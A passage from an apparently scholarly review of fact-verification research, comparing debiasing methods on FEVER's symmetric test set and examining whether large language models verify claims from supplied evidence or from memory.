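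But the benefit more likely comes from the choice of paths than from the subtraction, and the ablation removes both at once. In MuPlon's formulas, the model picks one or two cluster centres at random, depending on the number of labels, without regard to the claim, so the subtracted term is the same for every claim apart from random variation. For example, subtracting 0.2 from every REFUTES score makes REFUTES answers rarer, but it cannot cancel the effect of "did not" in one claim and leave another claim unchanged.

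Guo and colleagues also report that MuPlon scores 61.4% on Symmetric PolitiHop and 65.5% when the two claims share their evidence. They seem to have swapped Causal Walk's scores on these two tests. With the original figures, MuPlon leads Causal Walk by 4.4 and 11.4 points, not the 7.3 and 8.5 in their table. MuPlon's scores may be swapped too, because it does better with shared evidence, which should make the task harder.

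### Results on the same test version

Neither Causal Walk nor MuPlon has a published score on FEVER's symmetric set in these papers, so they cannot be ranked against the earlier methods. For those, the best comparison is by Utama and colleagues, who trained every method on the same BERT model five times and tested on both versions:

| Method | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
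|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.8% | 57.9% | 64.4% |
| Reweighting | 85.5% | 61.7% | 66.5% |
| Product of experts | 83.3% | 61.7% | 65.5% |
| Learned-mixin | 83.1% | 60.4% | 64.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 86.4% | 60.5% | 66.2% |

*Learned-mixin* is a variant of product of experts in which the verifier learns how much to rely on the claim-only classifier for each example. Reweighting, the oldest method, ties for first on version 1, leads on version 2 and loses only 0.3 points on FEVER.

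Version 2 is probably the fairer test because, if its groups include the original pairs, a verifier cannot gain on it merely by ignoring a cue. A verifier can gain this way on version 1. By the formula $(2-q)/3$, a claim-only rule that loses three points on the original claims gains one point on the new pairs. This effect could account for 0.8 of the 3.8 points that product of experts gained on version 1. No method in this comparison gained more than 2.1 points on version 2.

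Results from other teams are comparable only as changes from each team's own baseline. These are all for version 1, or for scores that match it:

| Method | Tested by | FEVER | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Schuster and colleagues | 86.2% → 84.6% | 58.3% → 61.6% |
| Product of experts | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 86.0% → 84.5% or 86.5% | 56.5% → 66.3% |
| Product of experts | Lee and colleagues | 86.4% → 86.1% | 59.1% → 63.9% |
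| Debiased focal loss | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 86.0% → 83.1% | 56.5% → 64.0% |
| Weak learner | Sanh and colleagues | 85.6% → 82.0% | 55.1% → 60.0% |
| CrossAug | Lee and colleagues | 86.4% → 85.1% | 59.1% → 68.2% |
| IBADR | Wang and colleagues | 87.1% → 89.6% | 56.5% → 70.0% |

Product of experts gained 9.8 points in the original paper but 4.7 and 3.8 points when other teams tried it, so the often-quoted 66.3% is a poor guide to what the method usually achieves. Reweighting gained about the same amount both times. IBADR and CrossAug both add training data. IBADR has the largest gain, at 13.5 points, and CrossAug gained 9.1, close to product of experts' original result. Both results come from the methods' own developers.

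### Tuning on the challenge set

Most of these methods have a setting for how strongly to suppress the cue. If researchers choose it by looking at the test scores, the reported gain is too large. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raise this objection to a competing method, whose developers had selected their model using HANS scores. For a fair comparison, Karimi Mahabadi's team also tuned debiased focal loss on HANS. Raising $\gamma$ from 2 to 3 increased the HANS score from 69.3% to 72.0% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 84.0% to 82.8%. The HANS gain of almost 3 points from tuning on the test is larger than any gain that Utama and colleagues measured on version 2.

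The objection applies to some FEVER results more than others. Version 1 of the symmetric set has no development half, so a team that tuned on symmetric pairs would have had to use the test set. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues kept $\gamma$ at 2 and avoided data from the challenge sets in their main experiments. Confidence regularisation has no comparable setting to tune, and Utama and colleagues left learned-mixin at its default. Thorne and Vlachos tuned on one half of version 2 and tested on the other.

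Methods can also be selected to suit a test set less directly, which is harder to avoid. These teams knew that the symmetric set penalises reliance on claim wording, so most of them built a claim-only classifier into training. A good score on that set shows that the method suppressed a cue its designers already knew about.

### Do the gains carry over?

CrossAug's published results include two tests that nobody balanced against claim-only rules. One is Adversarial FEVER. The other, FM2, consists of claims that people wrote in a game to fool other players. Lee and colleagues give these scores:

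| Training | FEVER | Symmetric | Adversarial FEVER | FM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.4% | 59.1% | 50.0% | 41.2% |
| Product of experts | 86.1% | 63.9% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| CrossAug | 85.1% | 68.2% | 52.5% | 45.2% |

CrossAug gained 9 points on the symmetric set but only 2.5 on Adversarial FEVER. Product of experts gained half as much as CrossAug on the symmetric set but more on FM2. Gains on the symmetric set may not fully carry over because suppressing a cue does not teach a verifier to subtract dates or check both halves of a conjunction. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised the larger ALBERT model's score on adversarial claims by 8 points.

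(Guo and colleagues list CrossAug at 52.8% on Adversarial FEVER, next to 59.1% for ordinary BERT, which makes CrossAug look harmful. Beside its own baseline of 50.0%, it looks mildly helpful. The two figures in their table probably come from different experimental set-ups.)

Training a model to resist one cue doesn't make it resist others. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained inference models against cues in the hypothesis, accuracy improved on examples that a hypothesis-only model got wrong, but fell slightly on HANS, which tests reliance on word overlap, from 61.9% to about 60.5%. Training against both kinds of cue improved both scores. They also tested models trained on SNLI on ten other datasets that don't share its cues, and found gains of 0.2 to 3.8 points. They tuned the debiasing strength separately for each dataset, so an off-the-shelf verifier might gain less.

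Switching to a better pretrained model can help as much as most of these methods. In Thorne and Vlachos's experiments, RoBERTa with ordinary FEVER training scored 3.6 points higher than BERT on version 2 of the symmetric set and 1.2 points higher on FEVER.

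## Do large language models read the evidence or answer from memory?

Most of the verifiers discussed so far learned the task from tens of thousands of FEVER examples and could also learn which phrases signal the label. A large language model can attempt the task from a written instruction and perhaps a handful of examples, so it has much less opportunity to learn that "did not" usually means REFUTES. But it has trained on far more text than BERT, usually including Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's evidence. It may therefore have learned the relevant fact before it is given the evidence. Its training data may also include FEVER's claims and labels.

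A model can answer from memory because it saw the benchmark in training or because it learned the same facts elsewhere. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which tests search agents, points out that the usual contamination checks look for a benchmark's text in the training data, so they can't detect the second case. Even if every copy of FEVER were removed from the training text, a model could still learn the facts from Wikipedia.

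### How far memory goes

A claim-only test therefore measures something different for a prompted model, which can beat chance without evidence only by using stored facts, exposure to the benchmark, or a general sense of which statements sound true.

Large language models can verify many claims from memory. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) scores models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 for a perfect ranking of claims. GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 over nine datasets without evidence, while Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model, averaged 76.5 with retrieved evidence. GPT-4.1 scored 99.5 on simple generated claims about cities and 76.7 on the real-world claims of AVeriTeC. On the multilingual dataset X-Fact, it scored 62.8, ten points below Phi-4-mini with retrieval.

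Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (February 2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, compared five open models with and without gold evidence. The models had to choose between SUPPORTS and REFUTES. Each cell gives accuracy from the claim alone, then with the evidence:

| Model | HoVer | FEVEROUS | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.72 → 0.80 |
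| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 → 0.63 | 0.61 → 0.81 | 0.79 → 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.82 | 0.82 → 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.83 → 0.84 |

Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that the models can settle a substantial share of claims from memory. The FEVEROUS scores support this, since the two labels are balanced there and guessing would score 0.50. The scores on the other two datasets are weaker evidence. The published precision and recall figures imply that about 72% of the ClimateFEVER claims have the same label, so a model could score 0.72 by always giving that label. For four of the five models, they also imply that about 59% of the HoVer claims were REFUTES, although HoVer's development set is evenly split, perhaps because some answers were unusable. Always answering REFUTES would then score about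 0.59, compared with 0.64 for Qwen3-32B, and two of the smaller models scored below that baseline.

These results may not apply to the leading proprietary models, which probably store more facts. In the small AVeriTeC test by Usmanova and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 did almost as well without evidence as with gold evidence.

As with the older claim-only results, a high score without evidence doesn't show that a model ignores evidence when it has some. On FEVEROUS, Qwen3-32B got 36% of the claims wrong from memory and 18% wrong with evidence, so evidence halved its error rate. On HoVer, evidence lowered the error rate by only 1 point, from 36%. Many answers could still have changed, for example if evidence corrected 20% of them and spoiled 19%.

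Models can also do worse with evidence than without it. Bernardelle and colleagues hid the gold evidence in filler taken from Wikipedia's article on llamas. When the evidence was halfway through 16,384 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.52 on FEVEROUS, compared with 0.62 from the claim alone. A model that fell back on its memory when it couldn't find the evidence would have stayed at 0.62.

### Does the merged label explain the small gain on HoVer?

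Bernardelle and colleagues recast all of HoVer's NOT-SUPPORTED claims as REFUTES, including those that the evidence leaves open. If the evidence confirms three details of a claim and doesn't mention the fourth, the expected answer is REFUTES, even though nothing in the evidence contradicts the claim. A model that reads the evidence carefully could reasonably pick either label, so the relabeling would lower accuracy with evidence while hardly affecting accuracy without it.

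The size of the effect can be checked against Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, who also gave models gold evidence and the two labels "support" and "refute":

| Model | HoVer, 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.2 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.3 | 73.2 | 69.0 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 75.8 | 73.5 | 91.6 |
| o1-preview | 83.3 | 78.7 | 79.6 | 89.4 |
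| Llama-3-8B after their fine-tuning | 86.0 | 83.9 | 83.0 | 95.5 |

All of these models scored above 0.65, so the merged label can't be the main reason for Qwen3-32B's low score. The two studies also differ on FEVEROUS, where Llama-3-8B scored 90.3 and the similar Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.76 in Bernardelle and colleagues' tests. Something else in their set-up, perhaps the prompt or how they assembled the evidence, seems to have lowered accuracy on both datasets.

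The merged label may still explain part of the shortfall. Fine-tuning on data that included HoVer raised the 8B model above o1-preview, and such training can teach a model, among other things, how HoVer labels claims that the evidence leaves open. Scoring the contradicted and open claims separately would show how much this matters. Either way, scores of 0.64 and 0.65 are poor evidence that Qwen3-32B ignored what it was given.

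### Evidence written from memory

Memory can also help a system before it reaches the verdict. In *query expansion*, a language model writes a short passage that might verify the claim, and the system searches with both the passage and the claim. The developers of this method assumed that the passage would be hypothetical and useful mainly for its vocabulary. In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models were reproducing evidence memorized during training.

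They had seven language models write such passages for claims from FEVER, SciFact and AVeriTeC, and removed sentences that nearly copied the claim. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether any remaining sentence followed from the gold evidence. At least one did for 68.5% to 83.5% of FEVER claims, depending on the model and prompting method, compared with 28% to 59% of SciFact claims and 37% to 68% of AVeriTeC claims.

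Some of these matches may not require any knowledge. If a claim is true, a model that merely rewords it will produce a sentence that follows from the evidence, and the filter removed only near-copies. But rewording can't explain the highest FEVER figure. The test used 6,666 claims with gold evidence. If half of them are false, as in FEVER's balanced sets, at least 67% of the false claims also had a match. A few of those matches could be trivial, such as a sentence saying that an actor is an actor.

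The effect on retrieval is harder to judge. On FEVER, a keyword search with GPT-4o-mini's passages found 36.4% of the gold evidence among its top five results, up from 31.0% with the claim alone. The share was 40.5% for claims with a match and 23.8% for claims without one. Yoon and colleagues conclude that expansion helps consistently only when the model has reproduced the evidence. However, they compare the 23.8% with plain search on all claims and don't give plain search's score on the unmatched claims alone. Claims about obscure subjects are probably harder for plain search too, so expansion might still have helped with them.

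*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) uses a similar idea to score contamination in fact-checking benchmarks. A model writes evidence for each claim from memory, an algorithm pairs these statements with the human-selected evidence, and the score is the average similarity of the pairs. Unlike claim-only accuracy, this score is little affected by lucky guesses at the label. It measures what a model can recall, but not whether the model uses that information when it has evidence to read.

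### Separating the two

A test has to make memory and evidence disagree, or make memory useless. The main options are:

| Change | If the model uses the evidence | If it answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the evidence | it answers NEI, where that is allowed | accuracy stays high |
| Alter the evidence to reverse the fact | the verdict reverses | the verdict stays the same |
| Use facts newer than the training data | accuracy stays about the same | accuracy falls towards chance |
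| Replace names in both claim and evidence | accuracy stays about the same | accuracy falls towards chance |

The symmetric test set already tests whether a model relies on the evidence or on memory. Its invented sentence about Magic Johnson playing only for the Giants contradicts a fact that most language models will know. A model may reject such a sentence as a helpful correction, so the prompt has to instruct it to judge the claim only by the evidence.

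*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) altered evidence from fact-checking articles, with sentences that gave away the verdict removed. Of the 190 English claims, 181 were false. Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.0% with the original articles. It scored 22.1% when important details were changed in 40% of the most relevant sentences, and 16.8% when they were changed in 70%. Deleting 40% of the relevant sentences lowered the score less, to 55.8%.

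Shah treats the fall as a lack of robustness, since the claims are still false and people who spread misinformation do plant altered facts. For a verifier in FEVER's sense, however, the result is partly desirable. If the edited article no longer refutes the claim, the model should stop answering "refuted", and it did so in at least 120 cases. A model that relied on memory would have kept its answer. But Llama may have memorized too little about these claims to answer from memory, and its score without evidence would help settle this.

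Researchers can also test for recall without false evidence by using facts too recent for a model to have memorised. *Matter-of-Fact* (2025) asked models whether claims from materials science were feasible. Their accuracy was nearly the same for claims from papers published before and after their training data ended, which suggests that they weren't recalling the papers. But a model is less likely to have memorised a specialised laboratory result than an actor's birthplace, so this doesn't rule out recall on FEVER.

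### Hiding the names

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to remove the memory instead. They gave Qwen3-14B 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, and then the same claims with the names replaced by placeholders:

| Measure | Original claims | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Share of true claims recognised | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| Share of false claims recognised | 84.6% | 93.7% |

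Accuracy barely changed because 68% of the claims are false and the model answered "false" more often once the names were gone. The average of the last two rows, which gives both labels equal weight, fell from 63% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Most of Qwen3-14B's ability to judge claims without evidence therefore depended on names.

Lu and Setiawan interpret this as evidence that the model had memorised how events turned out. But hiding names also removes much of a claim's meaning. "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became a claim that some place had developed a vaccine to fight some person, because the software wrongly labelled the disease as a person. Nobody could verify that version, and the model's probability of "true" fell from 1.00 to 0.00. Their control is better evidence of memorisation, because hiding names had the opposite effect on an older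 model that can't have learned the outcomes.

Neither version came with evidence, so the experiment shows that Qwen3-14B has relevant knowledge but not that it uses this knowledge in place of evidence it is given. Replacing the names consistently in the claim and its evidence would test whether it does.

In the same study, Lu and Setiawan examine a second way for later knowledge to get in. Some of the evidence supplied with AVeriTeC appeared after the claim, so a fact-checker working at the time could not have read it. Accuracy was 84.4% with all the evidence and 78.2% with only the evidence they could date to before the claim. They attribute about half of the difference to hindsight. The rest comes from the model having less to read, because the filter left 54% of the claims with no evidence. Here the model may be verifying claims well, but with evidence that a real user wouldn't have had.

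### Changing the wording of the claim

A model that uses the evidence can still react to changes in the claim that shouldn't matter. In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) changed FEVER claims in 16 ways meant to preserve the label and left the evidence alone. The table shows accuracy for some of these changes. Mistral received six worked examples, Llama and Gemma received none, and BERT was fine-tuned on FEVER.

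| Change to the claim | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 77.4% | 83.8% | 94.0% |
| Contractions ("didn't") | 47.6% | 75.7% | 81.9% | 81.4% |
| Numbers written as words | 47.2% | 74.7% | 81.8% | 81.6% |
| Synonyms for adjectives | 46.8% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| Typing errors | 44.2% | 72.1% | 78.2% | 75.0% |
| Words in random order | 35.7% | 65.0% | 59.9% | 73.2% |
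| Look-alike symbols for letters, higher setting | 37.5% | 50.9% | 43.0% | 48.7% |

Mamta and Cocarascu conclude that language models are brittle. They also report an "attack success rate", which is the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, so it adds no information beyond the accuracy figures.

The scores for the mildest changes look odd. BERT lost 12 or 13 points with each of the changes to contractions, numbers and adjectives, even though these occur in different claims and many FEVER claims contain none of them. Gemma with six examples scored lower on claims with contractions (49.5%) than on claims with a random extra letter (57.7%). Some other difference from the original test, such as the formatting or the selection of claims, probably caused much of the fall. If the contraction scores are the right baseline, synonyms have almost no effect, while random word order lowers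 Mistral's score by 22 points and BERT's by 8.

Randomly reordering a claim's words can change its meaning, so it isn't a fair test of shortcuts. Swapping in look-alike symbols is closer to a test of whether a model can read the claim. In the examples that Mamta and Cocarascu print, models often switched to NEI when a claim was distorted, which is a sensible answer to an unreadable claim.

### Adversarial claims and Causal Prompting

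Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models from the Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 period on FEVER claims and human-written adversarial claims in *Causal Prompting*. The team overlaps with that of Causal Walk and applies the same front-door adjustment to prompting. Here the mediator is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

The method has the model write $m$ chains of reasoning for a claim and sorts them into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_K$. For one chain from each cluster, it finds training examples with similar faulty reasoning, shows the model the faulty and the corrected versions, and asks it to answer again $T$ times. The final answer $a$ is the one with the largest weighted vote:

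$$P(a) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|C_k|}{m}\cdot\frac{n_k(a)}{T}$$

where $n_k(a)$ is the number of times the model gave answer $a$ for cluster $k$. If 6 of 10 chains are in the first cluster, and the revised answers are REFUTES 80% of the time there and 30% of the time in the second, REFUTES gets $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.60$ of the vote.

| Prompting method, Llama 3 | FEVER | Adversarial claims | Difference |
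|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 90.0% | 76.0% | 14.0 |
| Written reasoning | 91.4% | 77.0% | 14.4 |
| Vote over several chains of reasoning | 93.4% | 79.1% | 14.3 |
| Causal Prompting | 95.4% | 82.3% | 13.1 |

Causal Prompting was the most accurate on both sets, but it narrowed the difference by only about a point, which looks more like a general improvement than the removal of a bias. It also shares Causal Walk's assumption that the bias doesn't reach the mediator, which is doubtful here because the same model writes the reasoning and the answer. Causal Prompting used the adjustment only on claims where the sampled answers disagreed enough, and reported results for the threshold that worked best on each dataset. Applying the adjustment to every claim made language-understanding results much worse.

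The first row is more relevant to the older FEVER results. Llama 3 lost 14 points on adversarial claims without any fine-tuning on FEVER. Unless it had learned FEVER's cues some other way, much of this drop must come from the difficulty of the claims. That difficulty could also explain some of the points that BERT-style verifiers lose on adversarial claims.

### Reacting to the source instead of the text

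Fact-checking systems that search the web sometimes attach a reliability label to each source, which gives models a new cue to rely on. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) swapped the labels "high" and "low" without changing the evidence text. They argue that a model should respond to the swap by changing its confidence or requesting another search, but should not change its verdict.

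Nearly all the models adjusted their confidence and their requests for more evidence in the intended direction. Many verdicts changed as well. This is the share of confident verdicts that changed on AVeriTeC:

| Model | Before further training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 15.0% |
| Veri-R1 (3 billion parameters) | | 20.3% |

Across three datasets and two prompts, the figure ranged from 4% to 23% for the Qwen3 models and reached 50% for Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model.

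Most of the trained 4B model's verdict changes were to or from NEI. It is debatable whether these are shortcuts, because a cautious fact-checker might well decline to rule on a claim when all the sources are unreliable. Su and colleagues accept this and separately report reversals between SUPPORTS and REFUTES, which are harder to defend. These reversals made up 13% to 40% of the changes on AVeriTeC with the neutral prompt. Most of the 4B model's reversals occurred when every label that changed had gone from high to low, which gives no reason to prefer the opposite verdict.

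The training data had an artefact of its own, since every claim with a low-trust source was labelled REFUTES. The 8B model's errors don't appear to come from learning that rule. Its reversals fell during training from 4.2% to 2.6% of confident verdicts, while changes involving NEI doubled from 6.3% to 12.5%.

As a remedy, Su and colleagues trained models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the swapped labels, keeping the same correct verdict. This reverses the logic of contrastive evidence, because the verdict has to stay the same when the cue changes. The training cut Qwen3-4B's share of changed verdicts by 7% to 35% in four of six settings, but had no clear effect on Qwen3-8B.

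### Checking only part of the claim

Language models usually write out their reasoning, which seems to show directly how they verify claims. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o-mini reason about 30,400 examples from nine datasets, not including FEVER. The most common strategy by far was finding a passage that matches the claim. Combining several sentences was much rarer overall, though one dataset of news summaries required it in about half the cases.

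Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that high scores mostly reflect finding and matching text. Their selection of examples probably exaggerates this, because they discarded the 21% where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the dataset's label, which likely include many of the harder ones. A model's written explanation also may not reflect how it reached its answer. In one of their examples, a small model checks the claim that water boils at 100°C against a document that gives 212°F. It writes that 100°C equals 100°F, then that 100°C equals 212°F, and answers correctly.

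Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested for incomplete checking through behaviour instead. A claim $c$ makes several assertions $c_1, \dots, c_n$. A thorough verifier accepts it only if the evidence supports all of them. A verifier that takes the shortcut checks only the most prominent one, $c^*$:

$$\text{thorough: accept if } E \text{ supports every } c_i \qquad\quad \text{shortcut: accept if } E \text{ supports } c^*$$

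We can't tell these apart using ordinary false claims, because claim writers usually made them false by changing the most prominent detail. So Liu, Rao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write claims whose prominent part is true and whose error lies elsewhere, and people checked the results. For an invented example, suppose 12 patients on a drug had headaches and 20 on a placebo did. In the claim "12 patients on the drug had headaches, more than on the placebo", the number is right but the comparison is wrong.

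The evidence came from clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts, with about 200 claims of each kind. The table shows how often models rejected ordinary false claims, and then the new ones:

| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% → 88.7% | 93.0% → 91.0% | 92.5% → 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% → 86.2% | 92.5% → 89.5% | 94.8% → 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% → 73.9% | 89.0% → 74.0% | 87.3% → 60.6% |

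Every model did worse on the new claims, but the drops are too small to support the inference by Liu, Rao and colleagues that checking the prominent part is the default. A verifier that always took this shortcut would accept all the new claims and score near zero. If a model takes the shortcut on a share $s$ of the new claims and otherwise does as well as on ordinary false claims, its score on the new claims will be $1-s$ times its score on the ordinary ones. Under that assumption, $s$ is 2% to 6% for GPT-5.4 and 15% to 31% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. GPT-5.4's drop on tables is also small enough to be due to chance.

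Even these figures may be too high, because the new claims are harder for a thorough verifier too. In a follow-up, giving models the relevant facts as a list didn't help consistently, but telling them how the facts combine did. This suggests that the models had trouble combining facts, as verifiers trained on FEVER did with dates and conjunctions, so stopping their checks too early may not explain all their errors.

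In this test, a cautious model can look like a thorough one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected more of the new claims than Gemini, but it also accepted only 52.6% of the true claims about charts, compared with Gemini's 75.6%. When Liu, Rao and colleagues told Gemini to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part, it rejected more false claims and accepted fewer true ones, which brought its results closer to Claude's. They conclude that the two models differ mainly in how much support a claim needs before they accept it.

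### Errors with the evidence in hand

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (November 2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues tracked evidence through a complete fact-checking system, using an open model with 9 billion parameters and 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC. When the system searched small collections of relevant passages, it gave the model complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The model still answered NEI for 34 claims that the evidence settles, even though it had complete evidence for 33 of them.

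These errors are unlikely to come from answering from memory, since a model doing that would probably abstain less often. In 15 of the 33 cases the model itself answered NEI. In the other 18 it gave a definite verdict, but the system's automatic checks overrode it. For example, one FEVER claim says that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model found the sentence that contradicts this and reasoned that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The checks found no supporting passage and changed the answer to NEI.

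Ten other models from eight families also made both kinds of error when given fixed sets of evidence. When the system had to search the full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by another 17 to 29 points.
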